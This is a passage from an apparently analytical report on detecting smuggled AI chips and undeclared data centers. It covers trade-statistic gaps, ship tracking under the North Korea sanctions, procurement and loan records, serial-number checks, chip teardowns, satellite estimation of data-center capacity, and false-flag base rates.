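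But a monitor cannot tell from the records how much larger the total is than what C4ADS found. C4ADS would have found about $13.4 million if $30 million of chips had taken these routes and its search had caught 45 percent of them, or if the total had been $10 billion and the search had caught about one dollar in 750. The finding therefore gives a monitor little reason to favor one total over the other. It does contradict the claim that no restricted chips reach China by these routes, provided that the descriptions on the forms are accurate.

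A monitor could learn more by checking whether the search finds shipments already known to be smuggled. If courts or customs officers have confirmed 40 such shipments, the monitor can look for them in the same databases. Finding 20 would suggest that the records cover the trade fairly well. If none appear, a low count of suspected shipments would be almost useless for estimating the total number smuggled.

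### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

In the spring of 2025, a jump in Taiwan's trade figures attracted wide attention. Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March, up 366 percent from a year earlier. In March 2023 the figure had been $3.4 million. It rose again in April, to $2.74 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, which linked the increase to smuggling investigations. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

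It was unclear what the figures measured. Tom's Hardware said the March figure covered all of heading 8471, which includes everything from laptops to AI servers, but its article on the April figure called the goods GPUs. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* also called them GPUs, and put Taiwan's exports of GPUs to Malaysia at $3.6 billion for the first quarter. The monthly amounts suggest that all three articles used the same series. Lennart Heim, a researcher who drew attention to the data, cited a narrower code beginning with 84718. That code would exclude laptops, which have their own code, and Heim thought the pattern looked like AI chips.

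Even if every dollar was spent on AI servers, the figures did not show where the servers ended up. Heim suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat new American export limits due on May 15, or that companies might be processing the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere. (The United States withdrew those limits before they took effect.) Malaysia was also building data centers quickly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described it as on track to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026. Many of the data centers' customers were Chinese, but renting them chips in Malaysia was generally lawful at the time.

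Taiwan recorded about $6.3 billion in exports to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. Even if smuggling explained the entire gap between Malaysia's and China's records for two full years, the smuggled goods would be worth only about half that amount. Their value would be higher if China listed some smuggled servers as Taiwanese or never recorded them. The surge was therefore poor evidence that the equipment had gone to China, though it was a good reason to ask what Malaysia was doing with it.

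Trade figures for chipmaking machines have been just as easy to misread. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's imports of these tools from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, while its direct imports from the United States fell by over a third. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributed the increase mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories in Southeast Asia, according to Nikkei Asia's *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, though the figures alone could look like a detour around export controls.

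### Checks to make before trusting a gap

The checks below, illustrated with the Malaysian case, use public data, and an analyst could do most of them in a few days. A gap that remains after these checks is a strong reason to look for the companies behind it, but it doesn't show how many chips were acquired.

| Check | Result that would weaken the case for smuggling |
|---|---|
| Add together the codes that traders might use for AI servers and their parts, such as 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 | The gap shrinks or disappears |
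| Include Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore | They are large enough to cover the missing servers, and the onward sales were lawful |
| Divide the value of China's imports by the number of units | The average price is that of an ordinary server, far below the $180,000 or so of those seized in June 2026 |
| Find out how each country counts goods in free-trade zones and in transit | Malaysia leaves out a lawful trade that China includes |
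| Repeat the comparison for goods that nobody restricts, such as printers | The gap is just as large in proportion |
| Repeat it for the years before the export controls of October 2022 | The gap was already there |
| Download the figures again some months later | Revisions have closed much of the gap |
| Compare the gap with shipment-level records, company accounts and data center capacity | Named companies can account for the servers |

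## Following cargo, companies and serial numbers

Investigators have to follow individual cargoes, buyers and machines to find out where goods missing from trade statistics went. They have the most practice tracking ships, largely because of United Nations sanctions on North Korea.

### Tracking a ship that is trying to hide

Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while they are moving. Sayari's *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records* explains that the system exists to improve safety at sea. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals, and commercial firms sell the resulting tracks. International rules require ships to keep the system on, according to The Quint, so a ship that isn't transmitting attracts attention.

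An analyst first checks whether a ship stopped transmitting for long enough to hide something. Suppose a tanker stops transmitting for 20 hours and reappears 50 nautical miles away. At 10 knots, that trip takes five hours, which leaves 15 for a detour and a cargo transfer. The analyst then looks for satellite images of the places the tanker could have reached. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images often show little more than a ship's length and shape. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, but their images can show the deck layout and whether two ships are side by side.

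Ships can also broadcast false names and positions. On April 4, 2023, the tanker New Konk's broadcasts, made under a false name, showed it sailing through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea. A satellite image showed it was actually in Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast. The UN Panel of Experts (2023), which then monitored the sanctions on North Korea, described this as a new form of deception for the country's suppliers.

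The panel also traced one delivery of fuel almost from start to finish. In January 2023 a supplier ship loaded oil at Mailiao, in Taiwan, and two days later transferred 4,100 tons of it, worth about $4 million, to a tanker called the Ever Glory. The Ever Glory waited near the port of Kaohsiung until February 17, when it met the Diamond 8, which was broadcasting the identity of a scrapped ship. The Diamond 8 reached North Korean waters around March 13. Satellite images showed the two tankers side by side, and the company that sold the oil confirmed the first transfer in writing. The confirmation mattered because an image of two tankers does not show how much oil moved between them, or in which direction.

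### Errors in ship tracking

Estimating total deliveries is less certain than tracing one cargo. One country gave the panel satellite images of 25 North Korean tankers making 46 deliveries in the first four months of 2023. It estimated that they delivered about 781,000 barrels, which exceeded the sanctions' annual cap of 500,000. Nobody had measured the oil, so the estimate depended on how full the tankers were. The total exceeded the cap whether they were 90 or 60 percent full. If the 781,000 figure assumes 90 percent, North Korea would have stayed within the cap only if the tankers averaged less than about 58 percent full.

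Two of the panel's experts objected that the figures were estimates and that the panel could not separate illicit deliveries from declared ones. The second objection matters for estimating smuggling, but less for judging whether deliveries exceeded the cap, because the cap covered declared deliveries too.

A missing signal can also mislead. Windward, which sells ship-tracking software, noticed that some ships had lost their signals in Sansha Bay, but satellite images showed them anchored where analysts had assumed they were. Windward also describes a Palau-flagged container ship that appeared in satellite images of the North Korean port of Nampo while a similar-looking Chinese ship manipulated its own signal, apparently to cover for it.

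Official denials also need careful reading. China told the panel that the New Konk and three other suspect tankers had no record of entering or leaving a Chinese port since 2020. That could be true even if the satellite images are accurate, because a ship can anchor in a bay without entering a port.

Detecting North Korea's illicit oil imports did not stop them. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that by September 2023, 55 countries had counted 87 deliveries that year, carrying up to three times the permitted volume of oil. China and Russia disputed the findings. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), North Korea had probably broken the cap for the sixth year running, and Russia and China blocked action. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel. That month it shipped more than 165,000 barrels to North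 Korea, according to an American official cited in AOG Digital's *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels*.

Eleven countries have since formed their own monitoring team, which relies on information from their governments and on open sources, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Private groups can still count ships. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that one human rights group counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. The count includes ships with lawful cargo, and such counts can also rise because satellites take more pictures. Governments sometimes seize ships. Cambodia has seized three for carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American memorandum cited in Kim's *Cambodia seized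 three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (2026).

### Why ship tracking would miss the chips

Ever Glory's 4,100-ton cargo of oil was worth about $1 per kilogram. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tons and costs roughly $3 million to $4 million, nearly as much as the whole cargo.

Even a large secret stock of chips would be easy to transport. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging, so the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 H100s would weigh about 2,100 tons, half as much as Ever Glory's oil. By weight, that is about 21 full loads for a Boeing 777 freighter, and a smuggler could spread the servers over hundreds of ordinary flights. At sea, they would be in closed containers that look like all the others on the ship. Intelligence agencies can still intercept small, valuable goods if they know which ship to stop, as they did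 with centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003.

Aircraft also broadcast their positions, but a flight track doesn't show what they carry. To find out, an investigator needs the air waybill, the shipping document that lists the sender, recipient, weight, number of packages and a brief description of the goods. Airlines, freight companies and customs services hold these documents but rarely publish them. When a freight company combines several customers' goods, the main waybill may name only the freight company and its agent, so the investigator also needs the separate waybill for each customer. A sender can easily write a false description, but the weight and insured value can expose it. For example, if ten 170-kilogram crates described as keyboards are insured for $2.5 million, the description is probably false. A government could avoid commercial paperwork altogether by using military aircraft.

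Ship tracking is more likely to detect a data center's power and cooling equipment than its chips. A transformer that can supply the 120 megawatts needed for 100,000 H100s often weighs more than 100 tons. Full backup power would take about 40 three-megawatt diesel generators, each weighing around 20 tons, and large cooling units are also heavy. Buyers may wait years for a big transformer, so an order could give early warning of a new site. But factories and hospitals buy the same equipment, and China makes its own. A site with 10,000 H100s could use smaller transformers, which are much harder to single out.

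### Records inside the country

Once servers arrive, someone has to own and pay for them, and often someone borrows against them. The ownership, payment and loan records may name the chips' final user.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead or disappear | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | Directors, shareholders and addresses | Stand-ins hold the shares; the government restricts access | Look for people and addresses shared with other companies; compare the company's age and business with its orders |
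| Public tender | Buyer, chip model, price and supplier | The buyer cancels the order, hides its name or removes the notice | Find the award notice and proof of delivery; save dated copies |
| Tax invoice | Seller, buyer, model and quantity | Related companies stage a sale; someone alters a copy | Verify the invoice number with the tax authority; find out where the seller got the goods |
| Loan filing | Number, value and location of servers | The borrower inflates the value or pledges the same servers twice | Compare serial numbers across filings; ask whether the lender saw the servers |

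A front company's apparent business often doesn't match what it is buying. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake real estate company was a front for sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China. In another case, prosecutors allege that three men used fake Thai buyers and forged end-user certificates to order 750 servers for $170 million. One company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

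Restricted chips appear surprisingly openly in Chinese public tenders. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) finds that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Many were part of large orders for other equipment, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no license to sell Nvidia products. For example, a state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

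Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, and like C4ADS's count of diverted shipments, the number is little help in estimating the total. Some of the 56 may not even have been bought. One of C4ADS's examples is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, with no contract awarded yet. If the count includes these 12, more than a fifth of the chips had only been requested. The contracts also don't show when the chips entered China, and an A100 could have arrived lawfully before the controls began.

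Larger searches of procurement records also find attempts to buy chips, which don't prove delivery. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and mapped a network of 374 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, about 500 of the records involved military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. Contract awards are stronger evidence, and WireScreen found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

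Some official records conceal the buyer's name. According to The Wire China, this generally indicates that the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organization. A monitor can use this as a clue, but a government that hides some names could also stop publishing the records.

### Sharetronic's invoices and the loan registry

Tax invoices suggest that the Chinese company Sharetronic obtained about 300 restricted servers. Bloomberg found two invoices, from May and June 2025, for 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers that Sharetronic had sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the Supermicro model takes H100 or H200 chips. The Dell model takes several kinds, all of which were under American export controls at the time. Both models first shipped after the 2022 ban, so the servers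 were probably not stock from before it.

The price supports this reading. It averages about $299,000 per server, or $37,000 per chip if each server held eight. That is reasonable for H100s or H200s and far too much for empty servers. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 2,464 chips, enough to do a training run of 10^24 operations in about nine days.

But the invoices record a sale within one corporate group, and Sharetronic had submitted redacted copies to a credit agency when it applied for loans, which gave it a reason to exaggerate what it owned. The invoices and loan applications also don't corroborate each other, because the same company could have repeated a false claim in both. Dell said it had no record of the alleged sales, which would be true if the servers never existed or if someone else had bought them first. Sharetronic said its equipment came through legal channels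 but would not identify its suppliers. The invoices are good evidence that Sharetronic had restricted servers. To confirm it, an investigator would look for the suppliers' invoices to Sharetronic and for the servers themselves.

Loan filings can be more detailed. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) describes records that Reuters found in a Chinese central bank registry. One transaction covered 128 servers at a Shanghai data center, with 1,024 chips and a stated computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 × 10^15 operations a second. That is exactly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s at a precision common in AI training, but also of 1,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The filings do not mention restricted chips or show how the servers entered the country, and their values may not represent separate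 purchases.

### Serial numbers and fake servers

Investigators can sometimes identify a single machine. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Bloomberg traced a rack pledged for a loan in Shanghai to the manufacturer Gigabyte. The most direct way to identify a machine is by its serial number. Manufacturers number each server and its main parts and record who bought them. If a server turns up in the wrong country, investigators can use its number to find the first buyer and ask where it went next. Inspectors can also visit the declared buyer and compare the numbers on the machines with the seller's list.

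However, labels are easy to move. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the smugglers in the Supermicro case sent the real servers to China, then set out thousands of nonworking replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later government inspection, a surveillance camera recorded two men preparing replicas, and prosecutors say they used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. These are allegations, and the only defendant known to have entered a plea pleaded not guilty.

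An inspector can defeat this trick by choosing machines at random, switching them on and reading the numbers stored in their electronics. The inspector can also set a demanding calculation with a time limit, which a replica cannot complete, but must make sure that the machine in the room is doing the work, not another machine connected to it from elsewhere.

Real servers may also leave after the inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed servers in data centers abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and sent them to China. The seller's records may be unreliable as well. PBS reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged people who worked for Nvidia and Supermicro over illegal server exports. Sales of more than eight high-end servers required company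 staff to visit the customer, so a dishonest employee could undermine this check for smuggling. An outside monitor should therefore compare the seller's list with the factory's production and shipping records.

### The TSMC dies inside Huawei's processors

A teardown can reveal where a chip came from even if every label is false, because the chip's circuitry is much harder to fake. Analysts take the device apart, grind down the processor layer by layer and photograph the circuits under a microscope. The layout identifies the design, and the size and structure of the smallest features help identify the factory.

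The Canadian firm TechInsights bought a card containing Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and used this method on the processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. In October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that the processor contained a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020.

TSMC lawfully made dies for Huawei's original Ascend 910 until September 2020, so one of those could have been old stock. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* explains that Huawei developed the new 910B design after losing access to TSMC. A TSMC-made 910B die therefore pointed to production after the ban.

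The teardown did not show how Huawei got the die, so tracing it took sales records. TSMC told the American government about the finding and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Huawei reportedly obtained about two million dies through shell companies, enough for roughly a million of its later 910C processors, which use two each.

One sample also says little about the rest. Earlier photographs of a 910B had led analysts to attribute it to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Huawei may have used both suppliers. If analysts test several randomly chosen processors and find TSMC dies in all of them, they can calculate a minimum share for the whole stock:

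minimum share = 0.05^(1/number tested), with 95 percent confidence

One positive result supports a minimum of only 5 percent, five support 55 percent, and ten support 74 percent. Processors from a single shop or production batch would not count as a random sample.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had examined the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older memory chips from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Analysts could do this because they had obtained the processors. If a state kept its chips in a guarded building, analysts would have none to take apart unless an insider smuggled one out.

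## Reading satellite images of suspected data centers

A large data center needs a lot of outdoor equipment for power and cooling, which is visible in satellite images even though the chips inside are not. The amount of equipment gives investigators who cannot enter the building a rough idea of how much computing power it could support. This method works far better for measuring a known building than for finding an unreported one.

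### Optical, thermal and radar images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like photographs. Resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, enough to show that someone has cleared a field or put a roof on a large building. The sharpest commercial images have pixels of about 30 centimeters. A cooling fan 5.5 meters across would span about 18 of those pixels, but about half the width of one Sentinel-2 pixel.

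*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of two large sites, concludes that identifying a data center's main outdoor features requires images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or finer. Identifying smaller fans takes sharper images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation, which shows how warm a surface is by day or night. The London company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 meters wide, so an analyst could see that a row of cooling equipment is warm but could not count the fans. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is too strong because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

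Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can image a building at night and through cloud. The best commercial ones show details about 16 centimeters across. Comparing two radar images can reveal new steel structures or disturbed soil, but the images are harder to interpret than photographs. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers still need to test on data centers.

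### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data halls and warehouses are both big buildings with flat, pale roofs, but their surroundings differ. Trucks and loading bays along the walls suggest a warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
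|---|---|---|
| Substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power | Gray lot with boxy transformers, thin steel frames and cables | In China and the Gulf it may be inside a building; it may serve a neighboring site |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | They look like shipping containers |
| Gas turbines for main power | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be miles away |
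| Air-cooled chillers, which cool water and blow the heat into the air | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | Hospitals and hotels have them too |
| Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water | Blocks with a few very large fans | Some air-cooled equipment looks similar |

The features that identify a data center in satellite images vary between companies and countries. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. A state that wanted to hide a data center could still copy the design if it accepted the need for more space.

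### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI converts fan counts into megawatts using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The table shows this method applied to a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The last step assumes Nvidia GB200 chips for illustration, although Google mostly uses its own chips.

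| Step | Omaha building | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the type of cooling | Cooling towers | Choosing the wrong type can make the answer useless |
| 2. Count the units and fans, and measure the fans | 7 towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans | Blurred images; equipment hidden indoors |
| 3. Estimate the heat they can remove | 210.5 megawatts | Up to a factor of two either way on paper, depending on how the operator runs the equipment |
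| 4. Divide by an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the power of the computers ("IT power") | About 175 to 210 megawatts | The overhead is an assumption, here between 1 and 1.2 |
| 5. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network | About 84,000 to 101,000 chips | The chip model is often a guess |

In Omaha, a public permit gave the towers' water flow, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling. The model's result was within 1 percent of that. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. These comparisons make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune the model. Overall, Epoch AI expects the true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate 80 percent of the time. For an estimate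 of 100 megawatts, that means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

The worst known mistake came at the first step, when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The analysts caught the error because their cooling-tower formula gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The same mistake at a site with fewer fans might have produced a believable number.

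Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drawn from sources that included company statements and the cooling model. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A monitor studying a secret site would probably have only the images.

### The estimate for Colossus

Colossus, a data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful test because the local utility published its power supply. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI calculated a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. Colossus reportedly had room for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts of the published capacity per chip, so the calculated range would support anywhere from 133,000 to 333,000 chips. The site also mixes cooling towers with air-cooled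 chillers, so an analyst has to identify and count both.

The substations gave a better estimate. The utility had labeled one as 8 megawatts and another, which was still planned, as 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one. Counting it as another 150 megawatts brings the total to 308, within 3 percent of the published figure. But the calculation relied on the utility's labels, which a monitor would not have for a secret site.

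Counting equipment is easier than estimating its capacity. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. By then xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines. The April photographs came from a flight commissioned to take them. A foreign government can refuse such a flight over its territory, but a satellite could have supplied the same count.

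The aerial photographs were strong evidence because they contradicted a specific number. A monitor would have similarly strong evidence if a state declared a 50-megawatt site and images showed enough cooling for 200 megawatts. Even if that estimate were too high by a factor of two, the site would have twice the declared capacity.

### What images cannot show about the chips

In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists agreed that optical images cannot show the chips, but replied that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

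Epoch AI's results since then partly answer the objection about power, but the objection about chip type still stands, and it matters a great deal in China. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, from Epoch AI, estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910C. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the larger site that followed Colossus, work out to about 0.84 kilowatts. If the Chinese site secretly held chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same power would support about 262,000 H100-equivalents, and the building might look no different from above.

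Epoch AI guesses the chip model from the chips the owner had acquired by the time the building opened. This is reasonable for a company that buys chips openly, but it is circular for a state accused of acquiring them secretly, because what the state has acquired is what the monitor is trying to find out. The monitor should therefore calculate the total for each type of chip the state might have and report the whole range.

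Old images sometimes help because a satellite can photograph a hall's floor before the roof goes on. The layout of the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go. Commercial firms keep large archives, so an analyst who learns of a building in 2026 may be able to buy a picture of its foundations from 2024.

### The steel frame in Ajman

Images are particularly useful for checking claims about construction. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed a marked perimeter and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate.

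On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the site's "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steel could not have been finished. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part of the site. Work could have continued in the 18 days before the announcement, but images from May 28 and June 10 showed that workers were still building the foundation layers, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The main reason for caution is that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

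Khazna also pushed back the opening date, from the third quarter of 2025 for the site to December 2026 for its first phase. The original date was ambitious, since data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to build.

Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a state hiding a data center would want to understate it. Satellite images can expose either kind of false claim, but each image shows a site only at the time it was taken. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, warns that images from June and November do not reveal what happened in August. If a claim depends on whether a site was operating before an agreement took effect, the monitor needs images from close to that date.

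### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers another site in Inner Mongolia, analysts used small details in optical images to infer when each building started operating. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges. Smudges on some of the cooling towers suggested that the first building was operating by June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor rose from its towers, but the analysts saw none over a second building, where a crane was still standing. By May, the second building had moving fans and cars parked outside.

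Spinning fans show that the cooling is on, but not how full the halls are. Epoch AI estimated that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, after adjusting for a report that about 76 percent of racks in the wider area were occupied. If only half the racks were occupied, the estimate would be about 53,000.

A thermal image can give more direct evidence of activity. SatVu, which sells such images, says they can show a data center starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. The physics is sound, but this is the company's claim about its own product. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images show a heat island at a data center in Pando, Uruguay. Some of that warmth could come from the roof and pavement, which heat up in the sun more than grass does.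 Comparing night images from before and after the suspected start date would help separate that warmth from the heat of the computers.

Thermal images also don't show what kind of computers are producing the heat. SatVu promoted its data center business with a thermal image of Rockdale, Texas, but the heat came from a cryptocurrency mine, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu may eventually be able to photograph a site up to 20 times a day. That would make it easier to see when a site switches on, but not to identify its hardware.

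### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, its analysts knew to search Madison County, Mississippi, only because they had read that Amazon was building there. They found a large patch of cleared land in free images of the area and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

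The Federation of American Scientists says that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. Searching is also expensive for anyone without their own satellites. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so even at $15 per square kilometer, one set of images would cost about $144 million. A cheaper approach is to look for newly cleared land in free images and buy sharper ones only for promising sites, though this would miss a data center inside an old factory.

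Epoch AI has become much better at finding data centers that their owners do not hide. In November 2025, it covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It expects to miss obscure sites, especially those under 100 megawatts, and it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A monitor therefore cannot assume that the rest of the world's compute is hidden, or that a building missing from Epoch AI's database contains no AI chips.

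Software could search far more images than people can. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Federation of American Scientists still describes automated detection as mainly conceptual, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result does not show that anyone could search a whole country this way, because that also depends on how often the software flags the wrong buildings.

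### Why most flags would be false

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 large industrial sites, of which two are illicit data centers. Its method flags 90 percent of illicit sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 illicit sites and about 50 lawful ones.

| | Illicit sites | Lawful sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 948.1 | 948.3 |
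| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

Although the method catches 90 percent of illicit sites, a flagged site has only a 3.5 percent chance of being illicit because the base rate is low, at two illicit sites in every 1,000. On average, the method correctly flags 1.8 of those two sites but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 998 legitimate ones, or about 50, which makes about 28 false flags for every correct one.

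A second test would help if its errors differed from those of the first. A heat test would rule out cool warehouses, but many of the false flags would probably be lawful data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which also give off a lot of heat. A list of declared sites might help more. If 45 of the 50 false flags were at declared data centers, removing them would raise the chance that a remaining flag was correct to about 27 percent. But the monitor would then need another way to detect secret chips inside the declared sites.

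The same search also has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one of the two illicit sites, if each has an independent 90 percent chance of being detected. The chance of a miss would be higher if the state designed a site to look ordinary.

### Small sites, tunnels and shared uses

Smaller data centers are harder to detect, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more like that of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling at data centers of three sizes with that of commercial buildings in the United States.

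| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very unusual on a small building: only 3 percent of buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Unremarkable: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
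| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Not unusual at all: 43 percent of buildings have similar units |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, so a row of cooling towers would stand out beside such a small building. A state could make its sites less conspicuous by spreading its chips across more of them. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 clusters of 5,000 chips, each of which would draw about 6 megawatts, below the level at which Clymer's classifier was reliable.

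Building underground hides the data hall, but satellite images may still show the construction. Excavating a hall of 2,000 square meters to a height of 6 meters would produce 12,000 cubic meters of rock, over a thousand truckloads. A state could avoid this excavation by reusing a mine or a military tunnel. The data center would still have to release about 10 megawatts of heat. A thermal satellite could detect the heat if it left through vents, but detection would be harder if it went into a river or the sea.

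A state may find it most convenient to hide AI chips in an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart think that the chips might need distinctive cooling, but that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Cryptocurrency mines offer similar cover, since they are also large, hot and full of electronics. An agreement could prohibit some kinds of concealment. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying START, a nuclear arms treaty whose parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means.

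### What power-grid records add

A grid operator's records can reveal a site whose cooling is hidden from view. AI data centers draw a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady 30 megawatts drawn by a building that looks like a warehouse would be very suspicious. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, so that consumption would suggest a total capacity of about 38 to 50 megawatts.

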